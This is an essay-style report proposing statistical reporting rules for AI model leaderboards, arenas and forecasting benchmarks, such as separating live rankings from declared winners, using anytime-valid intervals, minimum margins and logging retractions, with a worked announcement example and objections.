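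In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation released a draft, AI 800-2, and took comments until the end of March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes sections on choosing benchmarks, running them, and analysing and reporting the results, but doesn't mention repeated looks at the data. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, uses statistical models to measure the uncertainty in benchmark scores, with data from 22 language models on three benchmarks.

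Optstop, the UK AI Security Institute tool that Pilditch tested, comes closest to a stopping rule, but it addresses when to stop measuring one model, not when to announce that it beats another. The NIST draft and the international guidance do not cover arenas, because both are limited to automated tests and arenas rely on human votes.

### Eight candidate rules

Patra and Jha propose that a statistical result supports a claim only if the claim, how people collected and checked the data, and the method's guarantee all match. On most leaderboards they don't match, because the claim is "this model is the best" and people check the results daily, but the guarantee covers only one check. The following rules would bring the three closer to matching.

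#### Separate the live display from declarations

An evaluator can update its leaderboard every hour and still announce winners only under a stricter rule. It would label the rankings provisional and list declared winners on a separate page. Metaculus comes close to this when it compares bots with professionals once, at the end of a season, while its other standings keep changing.

This rule will cause some confusion, since the model in the top row will often not be a declared winner. The evaluator's staff also have to follow it, because a social media post congratulating a new number one counts as a declaration, regardless of the notice above the table.

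#### Publish the listing rule and the look schedule

A listing rule should require the same number of votes regardless of which model is ahead, such as 3,000 after public release, instead of a "stable" score.

To declare a winner, the evaluator can either publish a schedule of looks at the data, with a threshold for each, or use an anytime-valid threshold. A schedule needs fewer votes, but it controls the error rate only for the evaluator's own announcements. If developers can quote the table on any day, its intervals should be confidence sequences, which are at least 55% wider than ordinary intervals.

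An evaluator that declares only first place can use a milder correction for multiple comparisons than one that ranks every pair. Any model that isn't the sole best has at least one rival that is equally good or better, and it would have to beat that rival to be falsely declared the winner. With M models, the evaluator therefore only needs to require 20 × M units of betting wealth for the winner against each of its rivals. The chance of ever declaring a false winner is then at most M × 1/(20M), or 5%. For 427 models, the threshold is 8,540 units instead of the 3.6 million needed to certify all pairs. If the leader truly wins 54% of its votes against a rival, reaching the lower threshold takes about 2,800 votes between the two instead of 4,700.

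Some analysis plans can't be published in advance because they would reveal the test. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test authors publish a hash of the questions and answers before using them. A hash is a short code computed from a document, and any later change to the document gives a different code. An evaluator could publish a hash of its analysis plan in advance and the plan itself afterwards, so outsiders can check that nobody rewrote it.

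#### State what the score measures

A winner declaration should name the estimand, the model version, the service that ran the model and the dates of the data. According to the International Network, different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities, for example because one compresses it.

For benchmarks, the estimand also includes which questions the claim covers. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on the benchmark's own questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions that the benchmark represents, which it calls generalized accuracy. ExecutiveGov reports that the two can differ and need separate calculations. An evaluator who writes that a model is "better at science" is making a claim about generalized accuracy, but usually reports an interval that fits only accuracy on the benchmark's own questions.

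This rule adds a few lines of text. Treating each version as a new model is a larger burden, because its vote count restarts from zero.

#### Call unresolved pairs unresolved

When the interval for the score gap between two models includes zero, the evaluator should report their order as unresolved rather than "tied", which suggests that the models are equal. Arena already does this in part by reporting rank spreads.

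The table would often leave close races at the top unresolved, and sponsors and journalists may find it dull. The evaluator can still sort models by score, as long as it shows which adjacent models it can't tell apart.

#### Require a minimum margin

With enough votes, even a trivial lead becomes statistically significant. If two models have 100,000 votes each, a lead of about 5 rating points can reach significance under constant monitoring, although the leader wins only 50.7% of direct votes. Patra and Jha recommend setting the smallest effect that would matter before a study begins. According to the FDA draft, stopping a drug trial early for success typically requires a persuasive effect size as well as strong evidence.

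A lenient version of the rule asks for a significant lead whose estimate is at least, say, 7 points, or 51% of votes. Early on, this adds nothing, because a small sample can only make much larger leads significant. The strict version requires the whole interval to lie above the margin. For a true lead of g points and a margin of m, it multiplies the votes needed by about

(g / (g − m))².

With a margin of 7 points, the strict version takes 2.25 times as many votes as the lenient one when the true lead is 21 points, and nearly six times as many when it is 12. The lenient version is enough to support "A leads B", but a claim that "A is clearly better than B" should meet the strict one.

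#### Count withdrawn variants

An evaluator that offers private testing knows how many variants each developer tried, and it should publish that number with the score. If the score includes votes that the developer used to choose which variant to release, the threshold for declaring a lead should rise with the number of variants. If results are checked only once, a simple correction raises the threshold from 1.96 standard errors to 2.81 for ten variants and 3.11 for 27. Alternatively, the evaluator can count only votes cast after the developer made its choice, just as the international guidance separates the final questions from those used for tuning.

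Developers may object that disclosing how many variants they tested reveals how they work. Publishing the count without the variants' names or scores would reduce that concern. A stricter policy might lead developers to test privately elsewhere, where the evaluator can't count the variants, so collecting fresh votes is the safer remedy.

#### Rank forecasters by complete question groups

A forecasting benchmark should rank models only on groups of questions whose deadlines have all passed, so that early "yes" answers don't distort the results. This ranking will leave out some known answers for months, but the live display can show them with a warning.

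When declaring a winner, an evaluation body should also report how many separate events the questions cover. Readers can judge the evidence much better from "500 questions about 60 events" than from "500 questions" alone.

#### Log corrections and retractions

When a trial stops early, some data usually arrive after the decision. Under the FDA draft, sponsors report both the result that triggered the stop and the result with all the data, and investigate any change between the two that affects the balance of benefits and risks. An arena could similarly show the announced lead next to the current lead. For GPT-Image-2, these would be 242 points in April and 117 in May.

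The log should distinguish between a leader that a newer model has overtaken and a claim that later votes have undermined. Only the undermined claim needs a retraction, which the evaluator should publish wherever it published the claim. The main drawback of a retraction is embarrassment, which gives evaluators a reason to be careful before they publish a claim. Arena's changelog already records many changes of method, but often omits their effect on the scores.

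### An announcement before and after the rules

Suppose an arena has two new models, Heron 3 and Lark 2, with 10,000 votes each. Heron 3 scores 1,530 and Lark 2 scores 1,518. An announcement in the usual style might read:

> Heron 3 is our new number one! With a score of 1,530, it is now the best model on the text leaderboard.

Under the rules, the arena would write something like this:

> Heron 3 has the highest score on our text leaderboard, but we have not declared a winner. It leads Lark 2 by 12 points. Our 95% interval for the lead, which stays valid when we check the results daily, runs from −3 to 27. We declare a winner when the whole interval is above zero and the lead is at least 7 points. The scores show which answers visitors preferred on the questions they asked between November 10 and 30, 2026. They apply to the versions dated November 10 (Heron 3) and November 8 (Lark 2), each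 running on its developer's own service. Heron 3's developer tested eight private variants, and Lark 2's tested one. We excluded all votes from those tests. We will review this statement on January 15 and post any correction here.

An ordinary interval for the same gap runs from about 2 to 22 points, so the first announcement would pass a test designed for a single look at the data. The second announcement uses a wider interval, about three standard errors on each side, which includes zero. Correcting for the other models on the board would widen it further but would not change the verdict. If the lead stays at 12 points, the lower end of the interval without that correction would reach zero at about 15,500 votes for each model.

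Few journalists will quote two paragraphs, so the arena should also supply an accurate sentence short enough for a headline, such as "Heron 3 scores highest, but its lead over Lark 2 is unresolved."

### Objections

#### Readers want current standings

The rules leave the live table in place, since much of a leaderboard's appeal is that it changes daily. A customer who needs a model this week can't wait for a certificate and doesn't need proof that one model is better. If the options cost the same, that customer can reasonably pick the one with the highest score. The stricter standard applies when an evaluator publicly announces as settled that one model is better.

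#### Stricter thresholds delay true winners

This is a real cost, and its size depends on the gap. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Argon gained about 577 votes a day on Arena. If two new models both gain votes at that rate, their scores become precise enough for a typical true lead to pass after roughly this many days:

| True lead | One planned look | Constant monitoring of one pair | Constant monitoring, first place among 427 models |
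|---|---|---|---|
| 28 points (54% of votes) | 2 | 5 | 11 |
| 14 points (52%) | 8 | 20 | 44 |
| 7 points (51%) | 33 | 79 | 178 |

The last column uses a threshold of about 4.6 standard errors. The delay is a few days for a large lead but months for a lead of 7 points, and by then a newer model may have replaced both models. Arenas would therefore seldom declare a winner in such a close race, which is acceptable because a model that wins 51 votes out of 100 gives most customers little reason to switch. An evaluator that finds this threshold too slow can openly choose a higher error rate, such as 10%.

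The paperwork also takes time. Eglovitch (2026), in *EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline*, reports that drug companies praised the guideline overall but complained that they would have to do more to justify an adaptive trial than an ordinary one. Leaderboard operators have an easier task because they can write one plan and apply it to every model.

#### Developers will quote the raw rank anyway

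Judging by the history of statistical advice, reporting rules will probably change little. Patra and Jha describe a decade of new guidance on significance testing, during which the share of biomedical papers reporting p-values that had at least one of 0.05 or less stayed between 94% and 98%.

Commitments made before the data arrive seem to work better than advice. Some journals accept a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the results. In psychology, 44% of such studies confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary articles. Researchers may use the format for riskier ideas, which would explain part of the difference, but the difference is too large to ignore.

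An evaluator can't stop a developer from citing a public table, but it can decline to repeat the developer's claim, require developers who use its logo to use its wording, and give journalists a page where they can check the claim. In paid evaluations, it can also put the reporting rule in the contract. These steps would make it harder for a developer to present a raw rank as the evaluator's verdict.

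#### Small errors cost little when models change within months

The best argument against imposing reporting rules on casual leaderboards is that when two models are equally good, a buyer who picks a falsely declared winner loses no quality and may lose only the cost of switching. This holds for many individual choices.

But rapid turnover also produces more announcements. Suppose an arena has twelve races a year between equally good models, and people watch each race as its votes grow tenfold. At the usual threshold, they would see a false winner in nearly four of the twelve, compared with fewer than one at a 5% error rate. Early leads are also exaggerated, so a buyer may pay extra for a gap that looks twice its real size. The argument fails when a government uses the result to decide whether a model is safe to release, because replacing the model a few months later doesn't undo the harm.

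### Which rules suit which evaluator

An arena should start with the separate page for declarations, because this needs no new statistics and the arena controls its own announcements. The next steps would be to widen the intervals, since it can't control when others check the standings, and to report the number of private variants, which only the arena and the developer know. It has little reason to hide the interim standings.

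A forecasting benchmark gains less from anytime-valid thresholds. Its evidence arrives in a few large blocks, so a test that allows for constant checking may need years to reach a conclusion. It works better to fix a few dates for declaring a winner and base each declaration on complete groups of questions. With two planned looks a year, Pocock's threshold is only 2.18 standard errors, although each new year would need its own share of the allowed error rate if the same two forecasters are still being compared. Between those dates, the live ranking should show how many questions are still open.

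A government evaluator can follow clinical trial practice most closely because it usually has no public leaderboard. It can fix the sample size or stopping rule in advance, let one team monitor the results while another stays unaware of them, and publish a single report. Some government programmes already use blind testing, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes one that withholds its test data from models before the test. For a dangerous capability, the evaluator should also set a minimum number of attempts, since a short run without a success can make a risky model look safe. It should keep testing while the result is unresolved, and decide before the first attempt what to do if the deadline arrives before the result is resolved.
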